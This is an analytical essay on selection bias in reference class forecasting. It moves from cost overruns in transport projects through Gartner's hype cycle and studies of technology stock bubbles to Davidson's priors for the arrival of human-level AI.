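Part of Flyvbjerg's evidence that planners are biased is the pattern of their errors. If bad data or poor models caused the errors, he argues, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and they would have improved over the decades. In his data, rail projects on average cost 45% more and attracted 51% fewer passengers than forecast, and cost estimates had not improved in 70 years.

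*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that the first part of this argument fails. Suppose ten cities each propose a tram line that would really cost £100 million. Honest estimators put five of the lines at £80 million and five at £120 million, so the average estimate is correct. The government funds the five with the lower estimates, and each costs 25% more than estimated. The record then contains only overruns, because the five lines with overestimated costs were never built.

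Economists call this effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that approved projects will disappoint on average whenever a more favorable forecast makes approval more likely, even if there is no strict cutoff and the forecasts for all candidates are unbiased. The disappointment grows as competition increases.

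One simulation tested how much selection could contribute to cost overruns, using 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. It treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 schemes that then appeared to offer the most benefit for their cost. The chosen schemes overran by about 15% on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when the standard deviation was 50%. Published studies find average overruns of between 0% and 50%, so selection alone could produce most of that range.

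The simulation shows only the effect selection could have had, because Eliasson and Fosgerau had to assume the size of the errors. Measuring them would require the true costs of rejected projects, which nobody can observe. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception from other sources.

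Selection less easily explains the shortfall in rail passengers. If a railway attracts 51% fewer passengers than forecast, the forecast was about twice the true number, an error of roughly 100%. In the Swedish simulation, benefits were overstated by only about 30%, even when errors had a standard deviation of 50%. But the 2020 update weakens this point, because the average shortfall in rail passengers in its larger reference class is 25%, meaning forecasts were about a third too high. Selection among honest forecasts could produce an error of that size.

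The selection theory can be tested, because it predicts that the approved projects that turn out best will have the smallest forecast errors. But lying could produce the same pattern, since promoters of weak projects have the most reason to exaggerate. Flyvbjerg also cites interviews in which planners admit to skewing their figures, and these seem better evidence of deception than any average overrun.

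### The dispute over causes

According to Cantarelli and colleagues, other critics, including the engineering scholar Peter Love and his co-authors, attribute overruns mainly to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of foresight, and point out that estimators can also be too pessimistic. In a 2018 article with Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, Love called Flyvbjerg's findings "fake news".

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in detail in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). Much of the disagreement is about which budget to measure overruns from. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who made that decision were well informed. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would use the later budget, set when the construction contract is signed, which usually gives a smaller overrun. The right starting point for a forecaster depends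 on which estimate is being corrected, and for a government deciding whether to build, it is Flyvbjerg's.

The critics also object that Flyvbjerg's original 258 projects don't represent all transport projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree, and say they pointed this out in 2002. They add that any sample size is enough if the result is statistically significant, assuming the sampling was sound. Their argument depends heavily on that assumption. A significant result means that chance is unlikely to explain the overruns in the sample, but a badly selected sample can also give highly significant results.

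The cause of overruns matters less to someone who only wants a budget. A rail project that is likely to overrun by 19% needs the same extra money whether its planners were hopeful, dishonest or merely the winners of a competition. The cause matters a great deal to anyone trying to reduce overruns, since punishing dishonest planners won't help if there are few of them. It also affects how long the uplifts stay accurate, because planners who understate costs on purpose can respond to a known uplift by understating them further, which honest planners have no reason to do.

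### The projects missing from the data

The reference class leaves out rejected projects because nobody built them. This makes planners look worse at estimating than they are. But leaving out rejected projects is correct when setting a budget for an approved project, because it came through the same competition for approval as the projects in the class.

Of the ten tram lines, the five approved ones overran by 25%, so an analyst would recommend a 25% uplift. That raises the forecast for an approved line from £80 million to £100 million, its true cost. But it also raises the forecast for a rejected line from £120 million to £150 million, when the true cost is still £100 million. The projects in a reference class therefore have to be of the same type as the new case and have been through the same selection.

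Leaving out projects that were approved and later abandoned is a more serious omission, because a new project could also be abandoned. Park included only completed projects and acknowledges that this leaves out many of the worst. The British uplifts also come from completed projects. Suppose 100 rail projects win approval, 90 finish, and ten stop after their costs have more than doubled. If 72 of the 90 overran by 60% or less, a 60% uplift appears to give an 80% chance of staying within budget. Across all 100, the chance is 72%. As with the closed funds, the fix is to start from a list of approved projects and trace every one.

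Poor records probably make project results look even better. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that organizations which keep good records tend to manage projects well, and that managers with bad results have reasons to withhold them or to pick the most flattering of several cost figures. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), which draws on a large set of overrun data, gives a similar warning but also reports that the patterns hold across data sources, project sizes and periods. This consistency is reassuring about the projects in the data, but no test of those projects can show how the missing ones turned out.

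So the true risk for an approved project is probably higher than the uplifts imply, though nobody seems to know by how much. The method is still far better than trusting the planners' own figure. A forecaster who has to leave out the failures is safest treating the published 80% as an upper limit on the chance of success.

### What carries over to AI

Some forecasts about AI can use the method almost unchanged. A company planning to install an AI system has an IT project with a budget, so it can start from the 5,303 IT projects in the British update. It should allow for those data ending in 2017, before generative AI.

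For AI as a whole, the most useful lesson is to fix the class before making the forecast. A British planner can't pick a flattering past railway as a comparison, because the department published the classes and uplifts in advance. Someone forecasting AI's adoption could likewise publish an inclusion rule first, then include every technology that meets it. They could also use the full distribution of outcomes, as reference class forecasting does. A class of thirty technologies would show how many spread faster than electricity, how many spread more slowly and how many stalled, whereas "AI will spread like electricity" gives only one path.

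The numbers are much harder to copy. Filippucci and colleagues' adoption scenarios rest on only four technologies. The British analysts would consider even 19 railways too small a class, and railways resemble one another far more than those four technologies do. A railway's overrun can also be measured against its budget, but nobody wrote a budget for electricity in 1880.

Planners of nuclear fusion plants face a similar shortage, since no one has built a commercial fusion plant. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how they correct their estimates using overruns from other very large projects. It acknowledges that the risks may not transfer, but calls this the only practical way to base a correction on evidence. The approach is reasonable because a fusion plant is still a large construction project with a budget, however new its physics. A forecaster who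 uses past technologies to predict AI's effect on the economy needs a comparable reason to think the risks are alike. Even then, the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, as Flyvbjerg accepts.

Eliasson and Fosgerau's argument may apply to AI best of all, because it requires only competition and some uncertainty. Investors choose among technologies partly by how much they expect from each, so the ones that attract the most money will tend to be those whose prospects people overestimated. AI has attracted a great deal of money, so we should expect forecasts about it to be somewhat too high, even if every forecaster is honest and forecasts about technologies in general are unbiased. To estimate how much too high, someone would have to collect old forecasts for many heavily funded technologies, including the ones that failed, and compare them all with what happened.

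## What do the odds look like when failed technologies are counted?

To count failed technologies, a forecaster needs a list written before anyone knew which entries would fail, like the old directory of investment funds that Elton and colleagues used. The closest equivalent for technologies is the "hype cycle" of emerging technologies, a chart published every year since 1995 by Gartner, a company that advises businesses on technology. It shows the technologies Gartner's analysts consider worth watching and the stage each has reached. Gartner (2024) lists 25 technologies.

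### Gartner's hype cycle

The hype cycle is a curve of people's expectations of a new technology over time. Excitement rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", then collapses into a "trough of disillusionment". People then gradually find out what the technology is good for, and it reaches practical use on the "plateau of productivity". Gartner places each technology at a point on this curve, and in 2024 it judged that generative AI had passed the peak.

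The curve has no branch for a technology that falls into the trough and stays there, so anyone who uses it to forecast AI's future has already assumed a recovery. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, a 2024 article in The Economist, quotes the commentator Noah Smith, who expected AI to follow other technologies through an expensive build-out, a huge bust, and then a slow revival as people learned to use it. Britain's railways and the internet followed that path, but the article asks how many other technologies did.

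The investor Michael Mullany had earlier reviewed how Gartner's old charts turned out, in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), after searching for such a review and finding nothing useful. By Mullany's count, the charts had featured more than 200 technologies, and over 50 of them had appeared in only one year. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well".

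The Economist extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. It also estimates that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not recover. Its examples of technologies that have not recovered so far include carbon nanotubes and the idea of a 3D printer in every home.

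These estimates are rough because Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgment. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it is hard to say anything definitive with such "vibe-based data". But the estimates are far more informative than a list of famous successes, because Gartner's old charts include the technologies that later faded.

### Why neither figure is the chance of success

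The one-fifth estimate leaves out technologies that succeeded without going through the cycle, and the four-in-ten estimate applies only to technologies that have fallen into the trough, so neither is the success rate for technologies in general.

Suppose Gartner's charts had listed 100 technologies. Twenty of them would have completed the whole cycle, falling into the trough and recovering. If those 20 are four in ten of all the technologies that fell in, then 20 / 0.4 = 50 fell in, and 30 never recovered. The two figures don't show what happened to the other 50.

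The other fifty never went through a trough, but some still became widely used. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* gives the example of cloud computing, which spread in a fairly straight line with no euphoria or bust, and says that solar power and social media have followed a similar path. Others presumably faded before anyone got excited about them, or are too new to judge. The overall success rate could range from 20%, if none of the fifty came into wide use, to 70%, if all of them did.

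The true rate must be above 20%, because The Economist found that lots of technologies spread without going through the cycle, though it didn't report how many. If half of the fifty that never had a trough spread, the rate would be 45%. More precise inputs wouldn't help much. If the two estimates were really 15% and 65% instead of 20% and 60%, the range would be 15% to 72%. To narrow it, someone would have to find out what became of the technologies that never had a trough.

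The six-in-ten figure seems more relevant to AI, since Gartner had generative AI heading down from the peak in 2024. When The Economist's article appeared, the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services had slipped to 5.1%, from 5.4% in early 2024. By October 2025 the share was 10%, according to Census Bureau figures that Esposito and Zhang cite. Gartner's curve tracks expectations of a technology, which can fall while its use doubles. Gartner (2026) still describes the value that companies get from AI as uneven.

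A forecaster should therefore adjust the 40% chance of recovery for how AI's use has changed. Out of 100 technologies in decline, 40 will recover and 60 won't. Suppose 30 of the 40 double their use during the decline and 15 of the 60 do, so that doubling is three times as likely among technologies that recover. A technology that doubled its use would then have a 30/45 chance of recovering, or 67%. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how often failing technologies double their use while they decline. Gartner's old charts and some adoption surveys would be enough to start measuring it.

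### What counts as success

The success rate on a list also depends on how long technologies are given to succeed. Mullany mentions three entries from Gartner's first chart, published in 1995. Object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software, is now so common that it is rarely noticed. Emergent computing has disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

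Two of these three technologies succeeded if success means eventually coming into wide use, but only one did if it means doing so within ten years. Mullany chose the three as illustrations, so neither fraction is a base rate, but the success rate for the full list would also depend on the definition. A company deciding whether to buy a technology now may need the ten-year rate, while a historian would want the eventual rate.

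Counting from a later stage also raises the success rate, because some technologies have already failed by then. Dahlen (2025), on a personal blog, estimates that 31% of technologies at Gartner's peak eventually reach mainstream adoption, while The Economist estimates that 40% recover from the trough. Both could be right. Suppose 22 of every 100 technologies at the peak drop out of sight before the trough. If 40% of the remaining 78 recover, about 31 of the original 100 reach the mainstream.

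Dahlen also says that the successful technologies take more than seven years on average. Many technologies that peaked after about 2018 would therefore have been unfinished in 2025 even if they were going to succeed, so they shouldn't count as failures.

### Who chooses the technologies on the charts

Gartner's analysts choose technologies for their promise. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) notes that the chart is unusual in having so many entries with "transformational" or high expected benefits. No entry is rated moderate, and only one is rated low. The analysts can't know how the technologies will turn out, so this is not selection on the outcome, but the success rate applies only to technologies that impressed Gartner. That class is reasonable for AI, which has impressed nearly everyone, but would be poor for an obscure invention.

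A bigger problem is that a technology can leave the charts for several reasons. It may have failed, it may have become too ordinary to call emerging, or Gartner may have renamed it or merged it into a broader entry. Mullany calls an "alarming number" of technology trends "flashes in the pan", and the fifty that appeared only once are the obvious candidates. But some may be doing well under another name, so someone would have to trace them, like merged funds, before counting them all as failures.

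Gartner supplies both the list of technologies and much of the evidence about what happened to them. If its analysts lose interest in a technology that people still use, a researcher who relies on the charts will record a failure. Sales figures or user surveys would be a better test.

### Fifty-eight innovations, with and without bubbles

Goldfarb and Kirsch's fifty-eight innovations are a more careful sample, though the pair gathered them to study stock market bubbles. Writers on long-wave theory, which holds that economies speed up and slow down over periods of several decades, had already listed major innovations for their own research. Goldfarb and Kirsch selected innovations from these lists that had appeared between 1850 and 1970.

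Goldfarb and Kirsch's publisher advertises a study of 88 innovations. Thirty of these are more recent technologies, such as the internet, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, which Goldfarb and Kirsch used to test their explanation after they had settled on it. Keeping these separate from the other 58 was wise, because an explanation will usually fit the cases that suggested it.

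Many important technologies never had a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on the health of children with diabetes. *Wired*, quoted in the forum post *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*, lists lasers, freon and FM radio as other successes without bubbles, and airplanes, transistors and broadcast radio among the technologies that had them. So a technology doesn't need a bubble to succeed, and the absence of one isn't a bad sign.

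Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four factors that make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty about who will profit.** In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, from selling radio sets or from making transmitters, and investors could bet on any of them.
- **Pure plays.** These are companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology. Without one whose shares people can buy, there is nothing to speculate on.
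- **A persuasive story.** After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 companies connected with aviation sold shares to the public. The Hindenburg disaster ended interest in airships.
- **Novice investors.** People with little experience are more likely to buy when they can see that a technology is useful, even if they can't tell how anyone will make money from it.

Their best illustration is the electric arc lamp, because the same technology had a bubble in one place and not in another. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland in 1879. Rich local businessmen funded his company, and its shares hardly traded. In London, small investors could buy shares in electric lighting companies, and because they had up to two weeks to pay, they could buy more than they could afford. British electrical companies attracted £7 million in the first five months of 1882. In May, the company with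 the British rights to Brush's lamps lost £600,000 of its market value in three days of trading.

The proportion of technologies that have bubbles therefore depends partly on how easy it was to buy shares at the time. A base rate from the nineteenth century could be too low for AI, since almost anyone with a phone can now buy shares in minutes.

#### Booms, busts and bubbles

A boom and bust is a large rise in prices followed by a sharp fall. Goldfarb and Kirsch call it a bubble only if many inexperienced investors also entered the market and there was a recognizable story to attract them.

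Whether the telephone counts as a boom and bust can depend on the criteria a researcher uses. In 1879, investors would pay only $50 for shares in Bell's company with a face value of $100. Within months, after Bell settled a dispute with its main rival, the last few shares sold for $600. Shares in its successor rose from $145 in 1881 to $296 in 1883, then fell to $150 in 1884. By most standards, that is a boom and bust. But telephone shares were hard to get at first, and the average small shareholder of 1879 had invested about three times a worker's yearly earnings. Goldfarb and Kirsch say they can't tell whether the early buyers were speculating or sensibly rewarding Bell for settling the dispute. A researcher who counts only price movements would include the telephone, while one who requires novice investors might not.

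The stricter definition also makes part of their argument circular. If an episode counts as a bubble only when there are novices and a story, then every bubble will have novices and a story, whatever caused it. The fair test is whether these factors also predict booms and busts, which a researcher can identify from prices alone. Goldfarb and Kirsch could run that test because they use a separate measure of speculative activity, which they call "frothiness".

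They also claim less for their results than their university does. *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2019) claims that the four conditions help identify wild speculation "in every instance". The book says only that the conditions raise the chance of a bubble, and one chapter discusses technologies that, according to the theory, should have had bubbles but didn't.

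### Why another study found bubbles in 73% of cases

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, published in 2018 by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and two other business scholars, covers 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It reports bubbles in 73% of them, or about 37. This makes bubbles seem normal for major technologies, an impression that Goldfarb and Kirsch do not give.

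The two studies cover different technologies and define bubbles differently. Sorescu and colleagues looked for bubbles in the share prices of the firms that brought each innovation to market, so they needed firms with traded shares. Goldfarb and Kirsch kept technologies that had no such firms and so could not have had a bubble. Sorescu and colleagues define a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a fall, and do not require novice investors or a story. They identified bubbles with statistical tests, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018).

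An invented example shows how much these choices could change the result. Suppose that 20 of Goldfarb and Kirsch's 58 technologies had no traded shares to speculate on, and that 28 of the other 38 had a boom and bust. A researcher who studies only technologies with traded shares would report a rate of 74% (28/38), but the rate across all 58 is 48%. If seven of the 28 booms attracted few novices, only 21 count as bubbles under the stricter definition, and the rate across all 58 falls to 36%.

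A bubble doesn't mean that the technology failed, or even that every investor lost money. Sorescu and colleagues found that the innovating firms' shares beat the market, on average, from the beginning of the bubble to the end. Individual shares could do much worse. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in 1929, and $15 in 1932. Somebody who bought at the start and held on until 1932 lost about 65%, although the rest of the stock market had crashed too, and somebody who bought at the peak lost 97%.

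### Who decided that the innovations were major?

Both studies include innovations without bubbles, so they avoid selecting on bubbles. But they still select on importance, because they include only "major" innovations. In an earlier version of their work, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles*, Sorescu and colleagues (2014) were even stricter and studied only 16 "epochal" innovations. Historians and economists usually decide that an innovation was major long after it appeared, when they can see what it changed.

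The 73% is therefore the share of technologies with bubbles among those that turned out to matter. It can't show how often promising technologies turn out to matter, because the sample leaves out those that didn't. Suppose investors in the 1880s lost their savings on a machine that never worked properly, and everyone forgot about it. A historian of bubbles would want to include that case, but it would not be on anyone's list of major innovations.

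How much harm this does depends on the forecast. The lists include some disappointments. Goldfarb and Kirsch include the hovercraft and the Wankel rotary engine, which never came close to replacing the ordinary piston engine. AI already matters more than either, so a sample of major innovations is a fair comparison for forecasting whether AI will have a bubble, provided the definition of a bubble suits the purpose.

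The samples are much less useful for judging how often a crash leaves something valuable behind, because technologies that attracted a lot of money and then vanished are unlikely to be on a list of major innovations. Gartner's charts are better for this, despite their vagueness, because Gartner chose the technologies while they were still new.

### Companies from the dot-com boom

Researchers have also followed up companies from the dot-com boom, and fewer had failed than most people think. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, an article Kirsch co-wrote for the magazine strategy+business, describes an informal survey in which people typically guessed that about 90% of dot-com startups had failed. But in a random sample of companies that had sought venture capital in 1999, Kirsch and Goldfarb found that 48% were still in business five years later. In another study, 55% of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces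 for businesses stayed active for at least two years after the stock market reached its low in September 2002.

People remember the dot-com crash for its spectacular failures, such as eToys and the online grocer Webvan, and forget the thousands of small companies that survived. An AI skeptic who recalls the crash as a near-total wipeout is therefore relying on a selected sample, as is an optimist who remembers only Amazon.

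The article compares the dot-coms with independent restaurants, of which 39% survived for three years. The periods differ, but if each group closed at a constant rate, about 14% of the dot-coms and about 27% of the restaurants closed each year. Surprisingly, the companies with an untested technology lasted longer than the restaurants. One possible reason is that a company seeking venture capital has already persuaded somebody to take it seriously, which many restaurants never have to do. The authors conclude instead that investors had backed too few ideas. If investors had funded twice as many companies, more might have failed, but more would probably have succeeded too.

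Survival is also an easy test to pass. A company that has shrunk to two employees still counts as a survivor, even if its investors have lost nearly everything. Even Amazon had cumulative losses of about $2 billion at the end of 2005. If success had meant earning back investors' money within five years, the success rate would surely have been far below 48%.

### Industries whose share prices doubled

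The clearest inclusion rule among these studies comes from finance. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2016) examined American industries whose shares had gained at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have gained at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. An investor could have applied this rule at the time, without knowing what would happen next.

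Greenwood and colleagues found 41 such cases between 1928 and 2012. In 22 of them, or 54%, prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years, which the economists call a crash. The other 19 did not crash. Health companies, for example, more than doubled in value between April 1976 and April 1978, and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. Most accounts of bubbles leave out cases like this because there was no crash to write about.

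The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the earlier gain:

| Gain over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash within two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 100% | 54% |
| 150% | 81% |

These figures come from the same stock market over the same period. A forecaster who describes AI only as "an industry whose shares have risen a lot" could use any of them, so the inclusion rule has to specify the size of the rise.

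The definition of a crash makes as much difference. The economist William Goetzmann studied 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014 and found that after prices had doubled within three years, a crash wiped out the gains only 10% of the time, according to PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn’t always come down*. The gap between 10% and 54% is partly because a whole country's market usually moves less than a single industry. But Goetzmann's definition also requires a larger fall. Suppose an industry's shares double from $100 to $200. Greenwood and colleagues found that prices in the cases that crashed rose another 29% on average before the peak, which would take the shares to $258. A 40% fall would then leave them at $155. Greenwood and colleagues count this as a crash, even though the shares are still worth 55% more than at the start.

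Average returns can be good even when the odds of a crash are high. The 41 industries gained another 9% on average in the year after they qualified for the class, 5 percentage points more than the market. Large gains in some industries made up for the crashes in others.

The 41 cases also provide less evidence than 41 independent cases would, because some of them come from the same boom. Four were part of the dot-com boom of the late 1990s: computer software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment. Another four were part of the boom that ended in 1929. Greenwood and colleagues allow for this in their statistics and acknowledge that they have few observations. They also checked their results against industries in other countries, where large price rises again made a crash more likely.

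| List | Who chose the cases | What counts as the outcome | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's charts, as scored by The Economist | Gartner's analysts, in advance | Wide adoption after a trough | How many technologies succeeded without a trough |
| Goldfarb and Kirsch: 58 innovations | Researchers, looking back | A boom and bust with novices and a story | Technologies that never became important |
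| Sorescu and colleagues: 51 innovations | Researchers, looking back | A rise and fall in share prices | Unimportant technologies and those without traded shares |
| Companies seeking venture capital, in strategy+business | A random sample from 1999 | Still in business after five years | Whether survivors made money |
| Greenwood and colleagues: 41 price rises | A fixed rule, using past prices | A 40% fall within two years | What became of the technologies |

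### Is AI in a bubble?

AI seems to fit Goldfarb and Kirsch's description of a technology at risk. Nobody knows whether chip makers, AI developers or the businesses that use AI will earn most of the profits. The story that AI will change everything is widely known. Pure plays were scarce while the leading AI developers were private companies, but Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The role of novice investors is harder to judge without data on who is buying.

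That same month, Owen Lamont, an economist at the investment firm Acadian, put the chance that AI is already in a bubble at 70% (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). In January, he had said "not yet". He changed his view partly because well-informed investors have been selling stocks. Greenwood and colleagues' results give his reasoning some support. They found that price rises were more likely to end in a crash when companies were issuing a lot of new shares, and those companies, like the investors Lamont describes, are selling while prices are high.

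Lamont's 70% is a judgment about whether a bubble exists now, while Greenwood and colleagues' 54% is the chance of a large fall within two years. The two estimates are compatible because a bubble can keep growing for more than two years.

Goldfarb's record shows why the time limit matters. When Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble* asked in 2019 whether any new bubbles were forming, Goldfarb replied, "Certainly in machine learning", citing self-driving cars as an example. Machine learning is the technology behind today's AI, so if AI shares crash in 2027, someone could say that Goldfarb saw it coming. But an investor who had stayed away since 2019 would have missed the boom that followed ChatGPT. Greenwood and colleagues set their two-year limit to prevent this kind of scoring, in which a warning from 1996 gets credit for a crash in 2000. Under that limit, Goldfarb's warning would count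 only if the crash came by 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

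## How have forecasts of human-level AI dealt with selection in their reference classes?

A forecast of human-level AI can't be checked until such a system exists, whereas a warning about a bubble can be checked within a few years. Forecasters call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. No AGI has existed yet, so forecasters have to fill their reference classes with cases from other fields, and the cases that come to mind are again mostly successes.

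Davidson (2021) made the most thorough attempt to deal with selection in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that most people treat as the start of AI research. Every year this person learns how much effort went into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson concludes that in 2021 this person should have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, though he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible. More than a third of the period from 2021 to 2036 has now passed, but the report's treatment of selection is still unusually open.

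### Laplace's rule and the first-trial probability

The obvious starting point is the rule of succession, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you know only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days, the rule puts the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if you had also seen one sunrise and one failed sunrise before you began counting. After 64 years of AI research without AGI, the same rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the sixteen years to 2036.

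Davidson rejects this figure because the rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and a forecast that starts far too high is still too high after 64 failures. The result also depends on an arbitrary unit of time. Counting in two-year steps lowers the chance for the first decade to 83%, and counting in months raises it to 99%.

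The rule goes wrong because it ignores every other case. Davidson's example is a person who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month. The person would know from looking at other buildings that most last far longer.

He therefore replaces the 50% with a number that a forecaster can take from reference classes. This is the first-trial probability, the chance of building AGI in the first year of trying. If it is 1/N, the forecaster reasons as if N attempts had already taken place and one had succeeded, which he calls one "virtual success". After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). The chance of failing for another h years in a row is then a product in which almost everything cancels:

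(N+n−1)/(N+n) × (N+n)/(N+n+1) × … × (N+n+h−2)/(N+n+h−1) = (N+n−1)/(N+n+h−1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the forecast:

chance of AGI in the next h years = h / (N + n − 1 + h)

From the end of 2020 to the end of 2036, n is 64 and h is 16:

- N = 2 (Laplace's rule): 16/81 = 20%
- N = 50: 16/129 = 12%
- N = 300: 16/379 = 4.2%
- N = 1,000: 16/1,079 = 1.5%

The starting date matters little here, unlike in the adoption charts. With N at 300, counting from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%. The failures so far also matter little if the initial annual chance was low. Sixty-four failed years cut a chance of 1/2 to 1/66, but they cut 1/300 only to 1/364. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without it, so Davidson concludes that those decades are not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. The forecast depends mostly on N,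 which has to come from reference classes.

### Eleven successes and the missing failures

Davidson places the most trust in the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He lists eleven past examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. All eleven succeeded, and he acknowledges this selection bias.

Tom Davidson's optimistic estimate gives AGI a 50% chance within 50 years of effort, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/50. His conservative estimate, which tries to allow for failures missing from the reference class, gives a 25% chance within 100 years, or about 1/300. This correction, which he made by judgment without any data on failures, lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 4.2%.

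The formula also shows how many failures this correction assumes. The optimistic first-trial probability of 1/50 gives AGI a 60% chance by year 75, although only about half of the eleven winners had finished by then. A probability of 1/300 gives 20%. If half of the winners and none of the losers finish within 75 years, winners must make up 40% of the class to produce that 20%. The class would then contain about 27 fields, sixteen of which never reached their goal. That seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has identified those sixteen fields.

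Another problem is that the inclusion rule uses "feasible" in two senses. We know past technologies were feasible because somebody built them, whereas AGI counts as feasible only because most relevant experts think it possible. Alchemists thought the same about turning lead into gold, and nobody would now list alchemy as a serious field with a feasible goal. Davidson says his framework could handle alchemy if the forecaster chose a much earlier starting date and a higher probability that the goal is impossible. But those choices are easy to make only because we know that alchemy failed.

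#### Data that could replace the judgment

Davidson suggests listing goals that were as central to some scientific field as AGI is to AI research, and counting how many the fields achieved. He also suggests gathering predictions from about 1850 to 1920 of technologies that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, and counting how many came true. Finally, he would like to test the whole method on a list of what people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century. Such a list would include failures, as the 1977 fund directory did.

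The formula converts any success rate from these projects into a forecast:

| Fields that reached their goal within 100 years | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1/50 | 12% |
| 50% | 1/101 | 8.9% |
| 25% | 1/301 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 1/901 | 1.6% |
| 3% | about 1/3,200 | 0.5% |

Even a complete list would leave much uncertainty. If someone traced forty fields and found that ten had succeeded within a century, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40% because the sample is so small. That would put the forecast between about 2% and 7%, but anyone could check the count behind this range and add more fields. The failure rates of hyped technologies can't replace such a count, because most of those technologies already existed in some form when the hype began, while AGI is a research goal.

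### Three other classes

Davidson's other classes avoid this form of selection. One consists of transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. Nobody knows yet how these will turn out, so he can't have chosen them by their outcomes. He supposes that there are ten such technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them will arrive within ten years. Giving each a high probability would imply implausibly many breakthroughs, so he caps the first-trial probability at about 1/100. If he expected only 0.25 to arrive, the cap would fall to 1/300. Both figures are his own expectations rather than historical data, and he gives very little weight to the exact numbers.

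Another class covers technological developments that transformed work and society. A list of successes is the right one here because the forecaster wants to know how often such events happen per year, not per attempt. Davidson assumes that there have been two, and gives more weight to years with more technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind, so he arrives at an upper limit of 1/130. But two cases are very few, and he grants that neither may have had an impact comparable to AGI's.

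The last class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data, but he trusts it least because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

| Class | How cases got in | First-trial probability | Forecast for 2036 | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious fields | Eleven successes, adjusted by judgment | 1/50 to 1/300 | 12% to 4.2% | Most informative |
| Transformative developments | Two past events | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
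| Technologies sought in 2020 | Current projects, outcomes unknown | Below 1/100 or 1/300 | Below 8.9% or 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Mathematical conjectures | Notable, but not chosen for difficulty | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

He combined the four informally and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. His best guess was about 1/300, "perhaps higher".

### Mathematical conjectures and the proofs of 2026

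The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures take to resolve. Davidson reports its finding that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. At a constant rate, half of all conjectures would be resolved within about 118 years. Some selection may remain, because a conjecture proved within months may never become notable. But the conjectures were not chosen for being hard or easy, unlike the entries in most lists of technologies.

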